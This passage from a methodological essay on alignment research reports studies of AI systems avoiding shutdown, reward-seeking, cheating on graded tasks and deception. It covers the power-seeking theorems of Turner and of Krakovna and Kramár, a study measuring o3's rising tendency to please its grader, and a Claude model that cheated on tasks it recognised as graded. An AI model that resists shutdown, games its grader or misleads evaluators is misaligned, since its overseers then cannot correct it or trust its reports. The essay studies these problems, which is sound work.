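They also disagree with Li and Tao about what is missing. They think a language model learns to predict text about people's interests without having any of its own, so it would be a poor stand-in for a person even in a perfect environment. Their experiment can't settle this, because its environment was faulty too. The objection is less serious for alignment research, where the simulated model stands in for an AI agent. Today's AI agents come from the same kind of training as the model, so they may lack personal stakes too. The objection would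 become serious if developers trained future agents on the consequences of their own choices, because those agents might acquire interests of their own.

### Mechanisms that stop working in large groups

A mechanism can operate in a small group and disappear in a large one. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) predict when this will happen by multiplying how often a mechanism's information reaches a decision by how much the information changes the decision when it does. If the information travels through several channels that don't interact, they add the products for each channel.

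In one of the simulations with rule-based agents, the victim of a selfish act told four randomly chosen agents about it. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. When a public record replaced gossip, the information reached about 93% of decisions and the effect stayed at about 0.48. Information that reaches a decision therefore changes it by about 0.48/0.93 = 0.52, so at 1.3% coverage the total effect is less than 0.01, even though the agents would still have responded to any gossip they heard.

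Wu and Xiao predicted that the population at which gossip fails would be proportional to the number of agents who hear each report times how long the report lasts. The prediction held closely when agents had unlimited memory but failed when they could remember only twenty reports, plausibly because new reports pushed out old ones.

They found a similar collapse with language-model agents. In a group of eight, gossip led to ten punishments, but in a group of 64 it reached none of 945 decisions. The wording of the reports also mattered. The stated population size had no detectable effect on agents when they read only how many participants had complained about a partner, but it did affect them when they also read the percentage.

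This is a reason for caution about the simulated towns, which had ten agents each. If reputation kept Claude's town peaceful, the same model might behave differently in a market of ten thousand agents who mostly deal with strangers. The effect of size also depends on whether the same agents keep meeting. When partners met at random, cooperation based on repeated meetings collapsed at a population somewhere between 20 and 40, but on a grid, where neighbours keep meeting, a minority of cooperators survived even in a population of 100,000. Before starting a large run, researchers can often work out how frequently agents will meet.

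### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

The same question applies to mathematical results, because a proof covers only systems that meet its assumptions. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), proved that in many environments most reward functions favour actions that keep options open, such as avoiding shutdown. They proved this for agents that behave optimally and left learning agents for later work. Krakovna and Kramár tried to extend the result to learning agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

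Krakovna and Kramár start from the fact that an agent encounters only some situations during training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit everything the agent has experienced. They assume that the agent learns one of the reward functions that fit its training and that all of these functions are equally likely.

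Suppose such an agent reaches a new situation, where it can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. None of these outcomes occurred in training. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it collects a room's reward at every step. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the room's reward. These are four of the reward functions it might have learned:

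| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down (10 against 6) |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Stay in room A (20 against 3) |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Stay in room B (20 against 2) |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Stay in room C (20 against 1) |

The last three rows come from the first by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one room. All four fit the training equally well, because the agent never visited any of these places. An agent prefers shutdown only if the reward for shutdown is higher than the reward for any room, and each swap then produces a different reward function that favours staying on. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there are at least three that don't, and the agent avoids shutdown at least three times in four. With *n* rooms, it avoids shutdown in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, or 99% with 99 rooms.

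The agent can avoid shutdown without a survival instinct, because shutdown is one outcome among many and the agent can collect its reward only once. Krakovna and Kramár list their other simplifying assumptions: the agent has learned a goal, rewards can't be negative, later rewards count enough, the numbers of situations and actions are finite, and nothing in the new situation can lead back to a situation from training. They ask for further work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

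### Thorstad's objection and possible replies

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. This person will almost certainly walk away. If every goal consistent with past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional thing the person could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that trained models also learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and use them in new cases. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may therefore honour an unfamiliar one.

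The evidence favours him on this assumption. Even in CoinRun, when experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level, which suggests a bias towards one of the two goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and also found that salient features influence how agents generalise. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, some patterns of thought are likewise more likely than others before reward is taken into account.

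Large models can apply what they learn in training to very different situations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and accepting correction, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training does nothing to determine how a model behaves in new situations.

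A defender could reply that the theorem can be extended to cases without exact equality. Suppose training makes each reward function that favours shutdown *w* times as likely as any of its swapped versions. With *n* rooms, the chance of avoiding shutdown is then still at least *n*/(*n* + *w*). For 99 rooms, this lower bound is 91% if *w* is 10, but only 9% if *w* is 1,000. Thorstad's argument implies that *w* should grow with the number of rooms, since an agent that has learned to comply with shutdown requests will comply however many other options it has. The defender would need evidence from outside the theorem that *w* doesn't grow.

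A better reply starts from Thorstad's concession that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks. Good behaviour elsewhere might not extend to them. Two studies described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, show that the effects of training can spread widely or stay narrow. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user plan terrorism, unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task. A model could similarly accept shutdown in conversation but resist it during a graded task.

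A defender might also restrict the claim to very powerful agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results about power-seeking are more likely to predict behaviour if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This would make the theorem less relevant to current chatbots and more relevant to the systems that worry people most.

Thorstad is right that the theorem adds little evidence about real models, because its conclusion depends heavily on an implausible assumption. The concern about missing experience is more serious, but it depends on how models generalise and would be just as strong without the theorem. Thorstad supports the obvious remedy of including plenty of shutdown requests in training.

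### Testing a procedure and testing a trained model

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether toy settings can teach them anything about large models. Some think researchers can develop a training procedure in sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and then use it on real systems. Others defend small systems because researchers can understand them completely, and expect some of the lessons to hold at a larger scale. Critics reply that some behaviour appears only in large models, so researchers should study it there.

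The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish transferring a training procedure from transferring a trained model. In the first case, researchers train agents in many sandboxes, find that they turn out well, and then train a new system from scratch in the same way. In the second, they check one model in a sandbox and release that same model into the world.

Releasing a sandbox model into the real world poses an extra difficulty because "aligned" means something different there. An aligned agent in a sandbox helps the sandbox's inhabitants, which are usually programs. After release, it has to help people it has never encountered. It might also have behaved well only because it recognised that it was in a sandbox. Retraining from scratch avoids carrying over whatever the old model learned about the simulated inhabitants, but the new model may be capable of failures that the old one was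 too simple to have.

In the DReST studies, researchers trained gridworld agents and language models separately with the same kind of reward, so they transferred a training procedure rather than a trained agent. The language-model experiments tested whether that procedure works on a very different learner. They couldn't have shown whether any particular gridworld agent was safe to release.

Researchers also have to check that the procedure stays the same when they move from testing to use at scale. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, so it rewards completion even in situations where a human judge might reward the agent for stopping. If a developer tests a method with human judges and then uses it at scale with automatic scoring, the agents learn from a different signal, even if the algorithm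 is identical.

Reinforcement learning research has the same problem with claims about ordinary performance. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper about a new algorithm implicitly claims that its benchmark results will carry over to some other problem, which the paper often doesn't specify. He thinks the field still relies on variants of PPO, an algorithm from around 2016, because it has no agreed way to turn benchmark results into such claims. Safety researchers could avoid part of this problem by specifying the target system and which result in that system would count against their method.

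A procedure is much easier to transfer when researchers understand why it works, because they can then check whether the same reason applies in the larger system. Without an explanation, they have to test the procedure in a wide variety of sandboxes and hope that the real world falls within that range. A small, transparent system is often the best place to find the explanation.

But the critics are right about behaviour that depends on abilities small systems lack. Leike and colleagues' agent put a bucket on its head because this earned reward, without any concept of being graded. To find out whether training encourages a model to work out what its grader wants, and to do that instead of what its developers want, researchers need a model capable of such reasoning.

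### Checking theory against real training runs

Access to such models lets researchers test predictions from toy models directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards influence its behaviour.

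Good behaviour alone can't reveal this, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave copies of the same checkpoint opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. They broke it at these rates:

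| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than they had before reading the documents, probably because any discussion of honesty made it more salient. Since both copies had read about honesty, the gap between their rates is better evidence than either rate alone that beliefs about the grader affected how often they broke the promise.

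Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party, either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. Their first version failed because it used documents about only one party's preferences, and the models changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why this happened. When a model trained to please the leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. The new version used documents in which two parties had conflicting preferences, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party for each model.

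Højmark and colleagues used the same method with harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use. o3's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and EU law, stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any invented document, those comparisons should have changed too. This is good evidence that the run increased reward-seeking on coding tasks. However, the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and o3 is only one model.

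The result fits the general idea behind the toy model in *Physics of RL*, that training can select for reasoning about reward, but it doesn't test the model's main prediction, that more varied training tasks favour such reasoning. The o3 checkpoints differ in how long they trained, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and measuring reward-seeking in each copy. If reward-seeking didn't rise with variety, the toy model would be missing something important about real training.

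The equation that Soubki and colleagues borrowed from evolutionary biology can't yet make such a prediction. It needs each answer's probability after the update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. This is true even for their toy learner, where they could calculate everything exactly because there were only 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. In that learner, a trait that earned no reward became more common when it was positively correlated with good answers and less common when it was negatively correlated with them.

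In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues aim to describe what causes such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it empirically across different models and training pipelines, and hope it will let people test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

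A stricter test would use the method of Wu and Xiao, who recorded their predictions before running their simulations and reported the one that failed. Researchers would measure the pressures at an early checkpoint, publish a prediction of how common a trait will be later in the run, and only then examine the later checkpoints. The o3 study shows that at least one company saves the checkpoints this test would require.

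## How much tentative and partial support is worth

Most simulation studies describe their evidence as initial, preliminary or tentative. These words cover two separate weaknesses. Support is tentative if it raises the probability of a claim only a little, or if a modest new finding could easily overturn it. Support is partial if it concerns one premise of an argument and leaves the others untested.

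A study's support can be tentative or partial without being both. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policies under the DReST reward are both neutral and useful. Their result is certain but partial, since a learning program may never find such a policy. Rehm directly tested whether laws help fishing communities in his simulated lake, but his evidence is tentative because the difference between communities with and without laws didn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons. More runs could make Rehm's result more certain, but checking the proof again wouldn't show whether a learning program would find such a policy.

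### A small rise in probability

Suppose the claim is that a training method makes AI systems accept shutdown, and we give it a probability of 0.30 before anyone tests it in a gridworld. If the claim is true, we expect it to pass the test 90% of the time. Tests in toy settings are easy to pass, so we expect it to pass 70% of the time even if it is false. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 300 would be true and 270 of those would pass, while 700 would be false and 490 of those would pass. So 270 of the 760 claims that pass would be true, and a pass should raise our probability from 0.30 to about 0.36.

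The test would fail for 30 of the true claims and 210 of the false ones, so after a failure our belief should drop to 30/240, or about 0.13. A failure should change our belief about three times as much as a success because we expected the test to succeed, and it would take more than four successes to offset one failure.

Now suppose the designer could have adjusted the board until the method worked, so that a success was 90% likely whether or not the claim is true. Then 270 true claims and 630 false ones would pass, and our belief should stay at 0.30. A failure wouldn't change it either.

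Success on a harder test is much stronger evidence. If a useless method would pass only 20% of the time, one success raises our belief that the method works to 0.66, about as much as six independent successes on the easier test would. Six runs of the same board with different seeds wouldn't count as six independent tests, because they share whatever made the board easy.

These percentages are judgments, and two careful people could disagree about them. But the calculation requires an estimate of how likely the result would have been if the claim were false, and authors seldom give one.

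Philosophers call any rise in a claim's probability incremental confirmation. Absolute confirmation requires the probability to pass some threshold, and Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, gives one half as the conventional one. A rise from 0.30 to 0.36 is only incremental confirmation, because the claim is still more likely false than true. An author who writes that a simulation "supports" a claim may mean incremental confirmation, and readers may think it means absolute confirmation.

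Support can also be tentative because it is fragile. Kevin Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld found that simulated communities of researchers benefited when their members were less closely connected. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2022), these results don't hold up when the models' parameter values change. Someone who had read only the earlier papers might reasonably have thought the benefit was very likely, but whether it held up depended on variations that nobody had tried yet.

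### Evidence for one premise

Suppose a claim needs two independent premises, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The claim then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If excellent research raises the first premise's probability to 0.95, the claim's probability rises to 0.38. Even a proof of that premise would raise it only to 0.40. If the first premise instead stayed at 0.6 and research raised the second from 0.4 to 0.75, the claim's probability would rise to 0.45, although the evidence would be no better.

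An argument from a simulation to a claim about alignment often has two premises. The first is that the result holds in the simulation, and the second is that the simulation resembles real AI in the relevant respects. Researchers can strengthen the evidence for the first by running more seeds and trying more settings. The second is harder to study and usually less certain, so researchers may be tempted to keep working on the first long after further work adds little support for the conclusion.

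If the premises aren't independent, we need the probability of the second given that the first is true. Making one premise more probable can even make the other less probable. A modeller who removes features until the program is easy to verify makes the first premise more probable, but may also remove whatever made the model resemble its target.

When the claim rises from 0.24 to 0.38, the second premise stays at 0.4. This is easy to miss if an author states the two premises together, for example by claiming that a reward works on gridworld agents and would work on advanced ones. Lehtinen gives an extreme example, in which someone adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to a successful model. The enlarged model still yields the right result, but this is no reason to believe more strongly that the moon is made of cheese. He adopts the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's condition that evidence for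 a whole supports one of its parts only if that part is needed to make the evidence likely. The gridworld results would be just as likely if the reward failed completely on advanced agents, so they support only the first half of the claim.

### Levins's independent lies

If one toy model raises our belief from 0.30 to 0.36, several that agree might raise it much further. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much such agreement should count. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of a living community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and that its solution would mean nothing to us. Biologists therefore use simple models with false assumptions, and they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

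Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. One model allowed only separate types of habitat, and another allowed a continuous range. Both calculated the best possible population and ignored genetics, so he added a third model with an explicit gene, whose results broadly matched theirs.

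Levins also gave an example of agreement between models that means little. Two different models imply that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. Levins noticed that both models also make overcrowded populations crash faster when the growth rate is high, an assumption nobody had intended to make. The result can reverse if something outside the model kills a fixed fraction *p* of the population. The stable population is then *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), where *K* is the number the environment can support and *r* is the growth rate. With *K* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, a species with *r* = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with *r* = 0.5 settles at 800.

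### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, made a general objection to arguments that rely on agreement among models. If we know that one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. In those cases the models may agree only because they have something in common, such as a false assumption.

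Eicher's simulation and Harris's proof about self-designing AIs use very different mathematics, and both imply that deception can persist under selection. But neither includes a fitness penalty for deception, and a large enough penalty could reverse both results. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about whether that penalty is small for real AI systems.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that agreement among models supports a conditional statement. His example uses predator-prey equations. In the simplest version, the average number of prey is *m*/(*ab*) and the average number of predators is *r*/*a*, where *r* is the prey's growth rate, *m* the predators' death rate, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring.

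With *r* = 1, *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, a field has 500 insect pests and 100 predators on average. A farmer then sprays a poison that harms both, lowering *r* to 0.8 and raising *m* to 0.7. The averages become 700 pests and 80 predators, so the poison has increased the number of pests. This is called the Volterra principle. If the field can support at most 2,000 pests, predators fall from 75 to 52 instead, but pests still rise from 500 to 700. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds when each predator can eat only a limited number of pests.

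On his account, the models jointly support the claim that, other things being equal, a general poison will help the prey if predator numbers depend mostly on the prey's growth rate and prey numbers mostly on the predators' death rate. To apply this to a particular field, a biologist still has to show that both dependencies hold there and that nothing else interferes.

Weisberg accepts that agreement doesn't itself confirm the conditional. Our confidence in it comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, the past success of the same mathematics in representing similar things. Alignment models vary widely in how much of this they have. The equations of reinforcement learning describe how real training programs update, so a toy model built from them has some low-level confirmation already, but models that use bell curves of beliefs with a true value and a test signal have no such record.

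### Which assumptions have to be independent

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, add that the models don't have to be independent in every respect. They separate the assumptions that describe the suspected cause from those that only make the mathematics manageable. Only the second kind need to be independent, so that false assumptions in different models are unlikely to cause the same error.

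Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region assumes that goods are costly to transport. To keep the mathematics simple, it represents this cost as part of each shipment melting on the way, like an iceberg. Other economists replaced the melting with ordinary transport costs and also changed the description of consumers' tastes, and industry in the model still clustered under broadly the same conditions. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that the result probably depends on the cost of transport, which is real, and not on the melting. When economists added a cost for transporting farm goods, the pattern changed, which suggested another cause to investigate.

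Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness would be worthless if the assumptions about the cause had no empirical merit. They also mention a case in which the method misled people. Several evolutionary models gave the same result, that selection between groups has no effect, but according to the philosopher William Wimsatt this was because they shared a bias.

These replies answer part of the objection. Agreement among varied models is a good reason to think that a result follows from what the models share. This support is partial because it bears on the premise about robustness but doesn't show that the models resemble real AI systems. Orzack and Sober are therefore right about claims concerning real AI systems, which are usually the claims alignment researchers care about most.

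In *Robustness Reexamined*, the philosopher Margherita Harris (2025) makes a similar point with a bathroom scale. A person's weight explains the number on the display only if the scale works. Similarly, a fact about the world explains the agreement among several models only if the models are adequate for detecting that fact, and their agreement doesn't show that they are.

The newest objection, which Lehtinen attributes to a 2025 paper by McLoone, Orzack and Sober, is that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from deriving a result, because whether it follows from the assumptions is a matter of logic. Lehtinen answers that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners and can rationally change their minds when they see a derivation. I think that is clearly right, since few people could have predicted the effect of the pesticide. But he agrees that such learning isn't empirical. To be empirical,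 it needs a link to data, for instance when the shared assumptions also predict something that people have measured.

The hint-following model that Soubki and colleagues trained is some evidence for an assumption common to many toy models, that training can spread a trait nobody rewarded directly. It is much weaker evidence for the toy models' conclusions about deception, because following a hint is very different from misleading an evaluator.

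### When ten models agree

Models that share an assumption can provide much weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose each of ten models, like the gridworld test, has a 90% chance of success if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. If the models are independent and all ten succeed, our belief in the claim rises from 0.30 to 0.84. But if there is a 50% chance that some assumption common to all ten guarantees success whether or not the claim is true, ten successes raise our belief only to 0.36, the same as one success from a single model that we trusted.

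Adding more successful models lowers our belief, which falls back to 0.32 with twenty successes out of twenty. Even if the claim were true, twenty independent models would all succeed only about 12% of the time, so the shared assumption better explains the perfect record. An eleventh model is therefore most useful if it drops an assumption that the first ten share, as Levins's third model did.

### How hedges disappear

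Later authors may drop the careful wording of an original paper. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg followed the 675 citations between 242 papers that discussed one medical claim. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis.

Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it, including two from that same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data, and most authors didn't mention them.

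One paper proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper dropped the "may" and cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine of them to papers that didn't discuss timing. In another case, three later papers cited a study as confirmation even though it had found no trace of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

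Review articles made the problem worse. By 2007, 63% of all citation chains ran through a single review that contained no data of its own. Most of the chains led back to the same four papers, but to a reader following the references they would have looked like a large, independent literature.

This is one case from medicine, so we can't use it to estimate how often hedges disappear in alignment research. But shorter versions of the drift have already appeared there, in Thorstad's description of the DReST agents as near-optimal and in the magazine article that turned the simulated towns into a contest between models. It even happened within one paper, between Eicher's abstract and his conclusion.

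People can easily drop a phrase like "initial evidence" when they repeat a claim, because the sentence still makes sense without it. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the evidence is weak or covers only one premise. Authors could better prevent misreadings by stating the limit in the claim itself, for example by writing that a table-based learner became neutral on the boards it trained on. Someone would have to rewrite that claim deliberately to make it about advanced AI.

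### Failures that nobody publishes

Greenberg's critical papers were at least available to anyone who looked. A simulation that fails may never leave the researcher's computer. Suppose a researcher tries three settings, each an independent test with the same 90% and 70% chances as before, and publishes one success. What readers should believe depends on what they know about the other two:

| What readers know | Probability of the claim |
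|---|---|
| One setting tried, and it succeeded | 0.36 |
| Three settings tried, and at least one succeeded | 0.31 |
| Three settings tried, and exactly one succeeded | 0.06 |

The published result is the same in every row. A reader who assumes it was the only attempt will believe the claim six times as strongly as one who has seen all three attempts. The arithmetic is the same if three research groups each try one setting and only the successful group publishes, so this can happen without anyone hiding anything.

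The two unpublished failures matter a great deal for a method claim, though not for a possibility claim. Researchers can reduce the problem by listing in advance the settings they plan to try, much as Wu and Xiao recorded their predictions, and then reporting the result of each one. It is hard to know how many failed runs alignment researchers currently discard, so readers should probably treat a lone success from an adjustable model as closer to the second row than the first.

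### Deciding what to test and what to deploy

One sensible-sounding rule is that weak evidence should guide what we test next but not what we deploy. The first half is easy to defend. A research group with time to test one of two methods loses little by choosing the one at 0.36 over the one at 0.30, because it can test the other later if the choice turns out badly. The arithmetic for partial support also helps researchers decide what to test, because it shows which premise is least certain. For DReST, that means testing models that can act to resist shutdown, since more gridworld boards would add very little.

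Tentative support may not change a decision when a mistake would do much more harm than a success would do good. Suppose that relying on a safety method gains 1 unit if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. Relying on it makes sense only if the probability that it works is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.36 doesn't change the decision, and neither would another success or two.

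But the threshold depends on the possible losses, so weak evidence can be enough when those losses are different. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents an accident that would cause a loss of 10. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the accident is above 0.10. A toy model that raises this probability from 0.09 to 0.11 should change the decision, although the evidence is no stronger than in the shutdown example. Weak evidence of danger can therefore justify delaying a release or adding a safeguard, even where equally weak evidence of safety couldn't justify going ahead.

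Developers may also have to choose between methods before strong evidence exists for any of them. If a company is going to release a model anyway, it should prefer the method with slightly better support, other things being equal. But people may then treat the method as proven and drop another safeguard because of it. At a probability of 0.36, a method may be worth adding to the existing protections if it is harmless and takes few resources, but it can't replace any of them.
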